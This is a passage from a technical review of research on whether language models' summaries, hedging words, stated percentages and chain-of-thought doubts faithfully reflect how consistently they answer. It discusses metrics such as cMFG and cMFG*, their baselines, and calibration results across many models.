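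Sampling answers and summarising them takes only a few seconds when the answers are short. For the instruction-tuned models, a greedy answer took 1.6 seconds on average, a chain-of-thought summary 2.5 seconds, and sample and summarise 3.7 seconds with 10 samples or 4.5 with 20. The sampled answers were often a single sentence, and sampling a long report 20 times would take far longer. Kirchhof and colleagues tried to avoid the extra time by fine-tuning a model to write such summaries in one pass, but the improvement didn't carry over to new questions.

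The summaries also mentioned the true answer more often. On Natural Questions, an average of 59.5% of the true answer's text appeared in greedy answers, compared with 62.0% in summaries from the direct prompt, 64.0% from chain-of-thought and 65.6% from sample and summarise. A language model judged that the true answer was present in 71.3%, 72.2%, 74.1% and 76.0% of cases, in the same order. A text that lists more answers will include the right one more often, but that can't explain why sample and summarise did better than chain-of-thought, because its summaries were shorter (178 characters against 248 for Qwen2.5 72B).

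A less faithful summary can still be more useful. In these figures, the chain-of-thought summaries describe the model's answers less accurately than the greedy answers do, but they are more likely to mention the correct answer. Someone looking for leads to check might reasonably prefer them.

### How large the gain is

Sampling improved Qwen2.5 72B's score from 91 to 84 (lower is better). Whether that is a large improvement depends on the best score a summary could reach, which Kirchhof and colleagues don't report. The human score of 90 can't be used as that limit, because it comes from different questions and the model slightly beat it.

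A better guide to the size of the gain is the score at which extra samples stop helping. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 72B scored 87 with its greedy answer, 84 with 10 samples, 83 with 20 and 82 with 40 or more (lower is better). If 82 is about as low as this kind of summary can go, 10 samples achieve roughly three-fifths of the possible improvement and 20 achieve roughly four-fifths. These shares are approximate because the scores are rounded. By this measure the gain is large, though it looks small on the raw scale. The chain-of-thought summaries scored 90, three points worse than the greedy answer.

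However, not all of the gain has to do with uncertainty. Llama 3.3 70B gave a uniform answer to 92% of the TriviaQA questions, yet 20 samples improved its score by three points. If the gain came only from the other 8%, scores on those questions would have to rise by about 37 points on average. In the Nobel Prize example, adding the missing laureates raised the score by only 18 points. That is a single example, but it seems more likely that the summaries also improved on questions with a uniform answer, by picking up details and wording that recur in the samples. If so, the greedy answer would not be the best possible summary for those questions, although Kirchhof and colleagues assume it is.

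Self-summaries help less when the model has a source to read. Kirchhof and colleagues repeated the test with nine models on HotpotQA, where each question comes with background text from Wikipedia. Sample and summarise still beat the greedy answer for all nine, but only by one to three points. The two prompts without sampling stayed within two points of the greedy answer, and for three models the chain-of-thought summaries were a point better. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to less varied answers. The result suggests that self-summaries matter less for systems that look things up before answering, at least when the text answers the question.

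In another experiment, each model summarised 10 samples, received 10 more, and then criticised and rewrote its summary. The results were mostly the same as when the model summarised 20 samples at once, so the revision seems to have added little.

When a model's answers vary widely, its summary becomes a long list. One question was which company announced in 2002 that it would move production from Malmesbury in Wiltshire to Malaysia. Qwen2.5 72B's summary listed Smiths Aerospace as most likely, followed by British Aerospace, Dyson (the correct answer) and four other possibilities. The summary shows that the model is uncertain, but the reader still has seven names to check.

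### Other ways to use the samples

Kadavath and colleagues had already tried showing a model its own answers in 2022. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls this method PTrue Sampling. The prompt contains a proposed answer and several sampled ones, and the confidence comes from the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's sampled answers into a multiple-choice question. A small separate model first groups answers that are compatible in meaning. Each group becomes one option, alongside "None of the above", and the original model chooses among them. The probability it gives to an option's letter is its confidence in that answer. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 32B's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.940 when the model was given eight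 extra samples, compared with 0.890 when it was given only its greedy answer.

Grouping the samples improved discrimination in every combination of model and dataset. When Cao and colleagues listed the samples without grouping them, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 32B fell to 0.874, which is worse than with no samples. The same happened in three of the other 13 combinations. If two wordings of the same answer are separate options, the model's probability splits between them and its confidence in each looks too low. The full method did well with as few as two extra samples.

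With this method, the model judges which option is correct rather than reporting how often it would give each one. A model that gave 1887 in seven samples out of ten could therefore still put most of its probability on 1878. That judgement may be more useful to someone who wants the right date. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which providers of closed models don't always offer.

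Another method combines the samples without querying the model again. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each answer into a form that suits the task, such as a category, a set or a list of probabilities, and then calculate the response with the lowest expected error. For the invented lighthouse, that response is the most common year, 1887, with an expected error of 0.3. If a question can have several right answers, the method keeps each answer that appears in at least half of the samples.

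They also apply the idea to answers that are themselves distributions. Suppose a model writes "1887 (90%), 1878 (10%)" in one sample and "1887 (50%), 1878 (50%)" in another. The best combined response under their measure is the average, 70% for 1887 and 30% for 1878. The difference between the two samples is a further sign of uncertainty, which a reader who saw only one would miss, so even a model that states a full distribution may need to be sampled several times.

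### Describing people's answers and describing one's own

Several later papers find that models describe distributions well. These distributions are not made up of the model's own answers to a factual question, so the findings may not contradict the SelfReflect result.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose option A with a probability of 70% and option B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%, which isn't surprising because the prompt contained the numbers. A harder test used 100 survey questions and measured distance from the real survey results with the same measure that SelfReflect uses. The distance was 0.22 for GPT-4o's description of how people would answer and 0.46 for the pooled answers it gave when playing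 individual respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that most general-purpose models describe human answers more accurately than they imitate them.

A model can contain a lot of information about how answers vary among people while its own answers hardly vary. A prompt that asks for "all possible answers" may draw on that information. This would explain why Qwen2.5 72B so often listed alternatives that it rarely or never gives, but the explanation is untested. If it is right, the gap should also be wider after post-training. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions in the prompt and the samples of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published every training stage. The distance grew from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 after the last stage. Further pretraining without instructions didn't have this effect on Qwen2.5.

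Other studies ask models for a distribution over answers but don't compare it with the models' sampled answers. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) asks for up to four answers plus "None of the above", with confidences that add up to 1. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), asking for such distributions improved factual calibration on several datasets, especially for smaller models, but worsened it for Qwen3 4B on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. The same paper describes a check on Verbalized Sampling, a technique that asks for several answers with probabilities to get more varied text. The check compared the stated probabilities with how often each answer occurs in a body of text, not with how often the model gives it.

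Training can also close the gap between descriptions and samples by changing the samples. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a small Qwen model to sample from distributions given in its prompt. Each output in a group receives a reward equal to twice the difference between its target probability and the share of the other outputs that match it. An outcome that should appear 20% of the time but makes up only 5% of the others receives 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.30, while one that appears too often receives a negative reward. When the prompt specified a probability of 0.005 for "heads", the model gave it 0.678 before training and 0.041 afterwards. This approach looks less attractive for factual questions, because matching the samples to an inaccurate self-summary would make the summary faithful but no more informative.

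### How far the result reaches

The SelfReflect experiment covers short factual questions, most of which have one right answer of a few words. It provides little evidence about essays, advice or computer code, where the possible answers can differ in many ways at once. It tested no closed frontier models and used Gemini 2.0 Flash only to help with the evaluation. The largest models it tested are now far behind the best available.

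Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, provide some evidence on newer models. Their benchmark compares what 18 models say about their own behaviour with what they do when sampled repeatedly. One task comes close to a self-summary: the model sees a prompt and must say how often its answers would have a certain feature. Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability of using one of Python's built-in functions in a short program at 0.92. It did so in one of five samples. Five samples are few, but if the true rate were 0.92, a result this low would occur about once in 5,000 tries. (It is an example that the researchers chose to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.)

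When explaining its estimate, the model mentioned the alternative that appeared in the other four programs, but treated it as rare. It identified the right options but misjudged how often each appeared, whereas Qwen2.5 72B often got the options wrong as well. In another task, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked whether a misleading remark added to an arithmetic problem would change their answer. Both answered no, but the remark changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

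Across the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues found that models did better than a simple rule that always predicts their most common or average behaviour, but fell well short of full accuracy. This result is more positive than "incapable", though the tasks differ too much from SelfReflect's for a direct comparison. Greater general ability didn't reliably help. When predicting whether an edit would change an answer, some small and mid-sized models beat the simple rule by a wider margin than several of the strongest models did.

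## Hedging words and percentages compared with repeated answers

A hedge or a percentage only has to convey how consistently a model gives one answer, whereas a self-summary has to list the answers the model might give and how likely each one is. Researchers can therefore score a hedge or a percentage by the difference between the confidence it expresses and the model's consistency when asked the same question repeatedly. Both numbers usually depend on another language model's judgments.

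### Scoring a response claim by claim

Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the decisiveness of a response's claims and the model's intrinsic confidence in them. A judge model splits the response into claims (or sentences, in some studies), rates how decisive each one is, and checks it against the resampled answers. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scores each resampled answer 0 if it agrees with the claim, 1 if it disagrees, and 0.5 if the case is unclear. Intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the average score.

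In the lighthouse example, seven of the ten samples gave 1887. Suppose the response is "The lighthouse stands on Carrow Point. It probably opened in 1887", and the judge scores the two claims at 1 and 0.6. If all ten samples agree with the first claim and seven with the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.1, and the faithfulness is 0.95. Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.3 and the faithfulness 0.85. On its own, "It opened in 1887" would score 0.7, so a model can raise its score by adding statements that nobody doubts.

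The original method also covers only explicit hedges. Yona and colleagues point out that a phrase like "either 1887 or 1878" expresses uncertainty too, but they exclude such phrases.

The scores depend on how accurate the judge is. In 2024, Yona and colleagues found that intrinsic confidence based on their judge's verdicts on contradictions had a correlation of 0.97 with intrinsic confidence based on their own labels. Decisiveness is harder to judge, but recent scores deserve more trust than early ones. Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 answers and compared the decisiveness scores with people's ratings of those hedges. The 2024 set-up reached a correlation of only 0.21. Liu and colleagues' own prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.67, and 0.68 on 800 longer texts. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.88 on short texts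 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### From single responses to whole models

A plain average of faithfulness would overstate how well some models report their uncertainty. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence, so it gets a high score if its answers rarely vary, even though it reports nothing about its uncertainty.

Yona and colleagues therefore proposed conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort responses into ten equal-width bins of intrinsic confidence, from 0 to 1, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results. As a group, answers that the model gives only one time in five count as much as answers it always gives, even if there are far fewer of them.

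This is a problem for models that are never very unsure, because their lower bins are empty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes a perfectly faithful model whose intrinsic confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0. If the six empty bins count as 0.5 each, this model scores only 0.7. A model with the same range that always sounds certain scores 0.62, only 0.08 lower.

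The same paper proposes cMFG\*, which averages only over the range of intrinsic confidence that the model uses. It divides the responses into bins of equal size and weights each bin by the width of the range it covers:

cMFG\* = Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here fⱼ is the average faithfulness in bin j, and wⱼ is the bin's width. The perfectly faithful model now scores 1.

### What a model can score without reporting anything

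Suppose a model always expresses the same confidence d, whatever its intrinsic confidence is. If its intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its score is

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

The table gives the scores for a few reports that do not depend on intrinsic confidence. The second column applies to both measures, and the third gives cMFG\* for a model whose intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0.

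| Report | Intrinsic confidence from 0 to 1 | Intrinsic confidence from 0.6 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Always 80% sure | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Always half-sure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| A random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The papers treat 0.5 as the baseline, which is too low. Yona and colleagues write that a model earns 0.5 if it always answers decisively or picks its decisiveness at random. This is right for a model that is always decisive, but random picking earns 0.5 only if the model picks between sounding completely certain and completely uncertain. The paper that introduced cMFG\* gives 0.5 for random or constant reports in general, but constant reports score higher than that unless they express complete certainty or complete uncertainty. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model's hedges contain any information about its answers.

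With cMFG\*, the baseline also depends on how a model's intrinsic confidence is distributed, and it can be high even when the range is wide. For example, a model might give 900 answers with an intrinsic confidence of 1 and 100 with confidences from 0 to 0.95 that average 0.7. With ten bins of 100 answers, the lowest bin covers almost the whole range and gets almost all the weight, so the model would score about 0.71 if it always sounded certain. This case is realistic because strong models answer many questions the same way every time.

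A faithful-calibration score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the score that the best constant confidence level would have received on the same answers. A reliability diagram also helps, because it plots average expressed confidence against intrinsic confidence. A constant report appears as a flat line, and a faithful one follows the diagonal.

### Asking models to hedge

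Yona and colleagues (2024) tested three Gemini and two GPT models on Natural Questions and on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. When simply asked to answer, the models never hedged, even where their answers varied a lot, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. This finding depends little on the judge's quality, because there were no hedges to interpret.

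Telling models to hedge when unsure helped some of them. The best scores were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, both on PopQA. GPT-4's prompt included four examples, but adding examples lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53. Both best scores are below the 0.75 that a model would get by always sounding half-sure. Decisiveness correlated only weakly with intrinsic confidence in plots, which are more informative than the average scores. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

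The instruction also raised the share of questions the models declined from 1% to 10%. The scores exclude declined questions, so they leave out some honest behaviour if the models declined where they were least sure.

Liu and colleagues extended the test in 2025 to 16 models and ten datasets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and reasoning. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four instructions for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The wording of the instruction made little difference, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

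Some of the lowest scores look like artefacts. Without a hedging instruction, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, where the model had to decide whether a given response contained a hallucination. A score of zero would mean that the models always sounded certain of claims that none of their other answers supported, which is hard to believe for a yes-or-no question. Without HaluEval, GPT-4o mini averages 0.50, the score a model gets if it always sounds certain.

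The researchers also tried two methods meant to improve factual calibration. One estimates uncertainty from token probabilities and gives more weight to relevant words, and the other asks the model to list facts and reflect on them first. The scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.29. Liu and colleagues conclude that such methods harm faithful calibration. However, always reporting the same confidence would score at least 0.5 if all levels of confidence occur, so a mismatch between the confidence scales may explain part of the drop.

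### What the MetaFaith prompts change

Liu and colleagues then developed MetaFaith to generate better instructions. A language model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the tested model receives before the question. The most successful version describes the tested model as highly aware of its own confidence and gives examples of hedging phrases. Across the ten datasets, these prompts raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.24 compared with a basic instruction to hedge.

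To see which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging phrases. The table shows the results on PopQA, averaged over the prompts from the two generators.

| Model | Basic instruction | With hedging phrases | With phrases and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
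| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues call the description of self-awareness crucial, but the hedging phrases alone account for about half to four-fifths of each gain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the models more ways to sound unsure. The prompts may also make models hedge more overall, which would raise cMFG even if the hedges appeared on the wrong answers. The highest score in the table, 0.75, equals that of a model that is always half-sure. People preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the basic instruction in 83% of comparisons, but this doesn't show that the hedges matched the models' consistency.

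### Recent frontier models

The paper that introduced cMFG\* mainly presents a training method that raised small open models' scores above 0.8. For comparison, it also tested three frontier models on the same ten datasets, using a MetaFaith prompt and as little reasoning as each model allowed.

| Model | cMFG | cMFG\* | Lowest cMFG\* on a dataset | Highest cMFG\* on a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
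| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.62 (PopQA) | 0.82 (SuperGLUE) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.55 (SimpleQA) | 0.77 (ARC-Challenge) |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 (PopQA) | 0.77 (SuperGLUE) |

The choice of measure changes which Gemini model looks more faithful. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably gains most from cMFG\* because it seldom has low intrinsic confidence, so the older measure would have had several empty or nearly empty bins. But under cMFG\* a model with that distribution can score well by always sounding certain, so its 0.70 doesn't necessarily show good hedging. GPT-5's 0.50 on PopQA is easier to interpret, because it is no better than a model would get over the full range by always sounding certain, even though the prompt asked GPT-5 to hedge.

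Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but more capable models may not hedge better. In the 2025 tests, more accurate models did not reliably score higher on cMFG.

In the training paper, MetaFaith prompting raised Qwen3 8B's cMFG\* from 0.54 to 0.63 but lowered its accuracy from 55% to 51%, whereas Liu and colleagues had found accuracy largely unchanged. The paper's comparison for Llama 3.1 8B is less reliable. Its ten cMFG\* scores for the untrained model are identical to the cMFG scores in *MetaFaith* for the best hedging instructions, so the researchers may have reused the old numbers instead of calculating new ones.

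### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

All of these scores are based on how people interpret hedges, so they may underrate how informative the models' hedges are. A model might say "perhaps" whenever it would repeat its answer nine times out of ten. Decisiveness scoring would count this as a mismatch, but a reader who knew the pattern could still learn something from the word about how consistent the model's answer is.

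Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models have such habits. For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across all sentences containing a given hedge. If three sentences with "I think" had intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the phrase would have a value of 0.7. They also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and kept only markers that appeared at least ten times. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets.

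The values were fairly stable within a dataset but less so across datasets. When the researchers used them to predict intrinsic confidence on new questions, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, with values from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 with values from a different one. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same hedge also tended to go with higher intrinsic confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. A reader would therefore need to know how hard the subject is for the model to interpret its "probably".

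Different hedges also had similar values. Liu and Cohan measured the spread of these values within a dataset as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for the lowest, to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the average value for Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers was 0.9, the standard deviation would be only about 0.07. Intrinsic confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task, so the researchers rule out the explanation that the models were about equally sure of everything.

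The order of the markers appeared more consistent, with a rank correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but much of this came from answers without a hedge, which tended to keep the same rank. Excluding those answers reduced the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for Qwen3 1.7B. For many models, then, whether an answer contains a hedge matters much more than which hedge it contains.

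Hedges may still differ in the uncertainty they express. In the larger models, their values formed several clusters, which Liu and Cohan interpret as a few coarse levels of uncertainty. Some of the changes in order may also be noise, since a value can be based on as few as ten sentences.

### Percentages and token probabilities

Percentages avoid the problem of interpreting words, but models may still choose the wrong number. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini more than 14,000 PopQA questions and had it state a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. They compared the stated confidence with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This mean is only a rough substitute for repeated sampling, because a model can word the same answer in several ways and the probability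 is split between them.

The two numbers had a correlation of about 0.54, so each explains about 29% of the variation in the other. Rewording the prompt or changing the scale to 0–20 or 0–100 made little difference. Neither number came close to the model's accuracy. About 62% of the answers were wrong, and both numbers had an expected calibration error of about 0.4.

Whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal can depend on its use. Zong and colleagues used each in turn to select the 45% of Llama 3 8B's answers that seemed most reliable. Stated confidence was slightly better at discrimination, as 57% of the answers it selected were wrong, compared with 61% for token probability. But token probability was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.44 against 0.53.

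Other comparisons also give mixed results. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence, far less than in the GPT-4o mini test. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier studies with different conclusions. One found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probabilities better on less common questions, and the third found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. The paper shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

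Another weakness of percentages is that models use only a few different values. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Percentages this uniform can't reflect differences in how consistently the models answer.

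The probabilities a model assigns to the digits of a percentage contain more information than the digits themselves. A model that writes "95" may also have given a substantial probability to 8 as the first digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses these probabilities to turn the stated percentage into a finer-grained score. On classification tasks, this raised AUROC by 0.9 percentage points over plain percentages and by 4.7 points over the token probabilities of the answers. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't help someone who sees only the text.

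## Doubt expressed in chains of thought

Reasoning models by default write a chain-of-thought, or trace, before answering. It often runs to thousands of words, and much of it sounds unsure. The model may propose an answer, add "wait, maybe not", try another and return to the first. The evidence is fairly negative on whether such phrases match the model's confidence at that step, but more encouraging on whether long reasoning makes the confidence it states at the end more accurate.

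### Estimating confidence at each step

Gani, Meskin and colleagues, in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested seven open-weight models on five datasets. These cover competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (HLE), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and stories that require inference (MuSR). They split each chain of thought into steps at blank lines, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how decisive each step sounded, and compared that score with an estimate of the model's confidence at the same step.

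Asking the whole question again doesn't give a confidence for each step, because a new trace takes different steps. They therefore used three other estimators.

Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) starts from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. It uses hidden states, the network's internal activity at each token, to find which tokens in a step relate closely to the previous step, and combines the probabilities of those tokens into a confidence qᵢ for the step. It then mixes this with the running value from earlier steps:

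pᵢ = 0.4 qᵢ + 0.6 pᵢ₋₁

If the running value is 0.9 and the new step has a confidence of 0.4, the result is 0.70. RCC is classed as a hidden-state measure, but it uses the hidden states only to select which token probabilities to include.

DeepConf takes the five most probable next tokens, averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other four then have tiny probabilities. Five tokens at 20% each give 0.20, and one token at 96% with four at 1% each gives only 0.46, so the score isn't a probability. The researchers chose the 8 to fit the range of values in early tests, and the gap between DeepConf and decisiveness depends partly on that choice.

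The sampling estimator measures confidence in a step by having the model continue ten times from the question and the trace up to that step. A small Qwen model judges whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, and the confidence is the share that are. To limit computation, the researchers sampled at most 20 steps per trace.

QwQ 32B's cMFG\* averaged 0.73 with RCC, 0.76 with DeepConf and 0.67 with sampling. The corresponding averages for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.66. These averages don't show that the hedges carry any information, because a model that always sounds half-sure can score about 0.75.

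Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling. For single steps, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.16. Expressed doubt is therefore related to how predictable the next tokens are, but hardly to whether the model would take the same step again. Even the correlation with DeepConf may partly reflect style, since a hesitant passage can probably continue in more ways than a flat statement, however confident the model is in its answer.

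The confidence estimators can disagree a lot about a single trace. QwQ correctly answered a LegalBench question about whether a sentence on powers of attorney overruled an earlier decision. Its trace had a decisiveness of 0.565, and at one point QwQ called the matter speculative. Confidence was 0.676 with DeepConf, 0.726 with RCC and 0.880 with sampling, which gave faithfulness scores of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.62, respectively.

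A model can also make a simple mistake when agreement across its samples is high. In a MuSR story, someone moves a logbook, and the model must say where a colleague would look for it. QwQ wrongly answered with the logbook's latest location after a three-step trace, and its sampling confidence was 1.00. The 8B model answered correctly after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535.

### Sounding cautious after reasoning training

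To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The table shows the values before and after that training.

| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | RCC confidence | DeepConf confidence | cMFG\* with RCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.819 → 0.694 |
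| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.914 → 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

The Llama model sounded far more cautious on SuperGPQA, even though both estimates of its confidence rose. The pattern is less clear for Qwen. Its DeepConf confidence fell by about 0.09 on both datasets, but its decisiveness fell much further.

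The training data may explain this. The fine-tuning traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and were full of hesitation and self-correction. A model that learns to write like R1 will also learn to write "wait" and "hmm", and there is little reason to expect those words to appear where the new model itself is unsure.

The drop in cMFG\* shows that tone and confidence matched less closely after the training, but not that the earlier hedges were informative. Before the training, Qwen2.5 sounded almost certain all the time and its estimated confidence was above 0.9, so it could score well without reporting anything about its uncertainty. The new tone may even suit readers better. QwQ, a much larger model, got only 47% of the SuperGPQA questions right, so a small Llama model that sounds half-sure may well be closer to its actual accuracy than one that sounds 80% sure.

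Training on R1's traces can also have the opposite effect. Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, had a cMFG\* of 0.55 on HLE with DeepConf. A model with the same base but trained on R1's traces scored 0.79, because it sounded more certain and had lower token-level confidence.

In short answers, models usually err by sounding too certain. Within traces, RCC confidence was higher than decisiveness in 65% of cases and lower in 27%, so by that measure the models mostly sounded too unsure. With sampling, the split was almost even, with confidence higher in 46% of cases and lower in 45%.

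Prompting didn't help. The researchers tried an instruction to express confidence based on the model's own perception, alone and with the most successful MetaFaith prompt, and the average change in cMFG\* was about zero under all three estimators. With the combined prompt, QwQ's scores on SuperGPQA rose by less than 0.01, and its decisiveness went from 0.676 to 0.673. The instructions seem to have had almost no effect here on how the model wrote its trace, which is a more basic failure than hedging in the wrong places.

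### Confidence stated after reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) compared the confidence percentages a model states with its final answers against whether those answers were correct. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B (a Qwen model trained on R1's traces) 270 questions. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting off the trace when it used up its budget and adding "Wait" to make it continue when it stopped early.

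Without any reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. This rose to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning and as high as 0.88 with the longest traces. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Because 80% is still far too high for wrong answers, stated confidence had become useful for ranking answers but was not accurate as a probability of being correct.

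Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so some of the improvement might come from the model giving different answers. The results on factual questions make this less likely, because 200 tokens of reasoning left accuracy there almost unchanged (51% to 53%) while the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

The researchers compared this with semantic entropy, which takes ten answers written without reasoning, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. With a similar number of tokens, semantic entropy scored 0.89 on the factual questions, slightly better than stated confidence. On mathematics it scored 0.86, against 0.73 for stated confidence, but the answers written after reasoning were right about twice as often.

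Podolak and Verma conclude that the model's stated confidence summarises the text of its reasoning, which brings up alternative answers, and that the model has no stored confidence it can read out. To test this, they had GPT-4o mini estimate from the reasoning trace alone which answer R1-32B would give. With the longest traces, GPT-4o mini's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for R1-32B's own stated confidence.

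This is good evidence that the trace contains most of the useful information, though the reader's scores and the model's had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they weren't the same signal. The stronger claim doesn't follow, because a model that fails to state its confidence without reasoning may still have information about it in the network, and 0.66 on factual questions is better than chance.

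*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on every calibration measure. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.042 for its reasoning counterpart, R1-32B, although their accuracy was nearly the same. The AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782.

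The count of 33 may need correcting. In the main results tables, every figure for Qwen3's thinking mode is identical to QwQ's, which suggests someone copied a row by mistake. The other reasoning models show the same pattern, so the finding doesn't depend on that row.

To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence at eleven evenly spaced points in each trace, from before the first token to the end. As the traces went on, calibration generally improved for the reasoning models but not for the others. The researchers then edited R1-32B's traces and had the model state its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA.

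| Trace the model saw | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without words such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives harmed calibration most. When the trace argued only for its final answer, the model was as badly calibrated as it was with no trace at all. Removing explicit reflection on confidence had little effect. Without hedging words, the model stated higher confidence, but its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better. On this dataset, then, the hedges lowered the model's general level of confidence but did not help it pick out the doubtful answers.

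Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4 32B's calibration error on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that stated confidence correlates more strongly with correctness in reasoning models. These models round their percentages less often, and 61% of the percentages they give are multiples of five, compared with 91% for other models.

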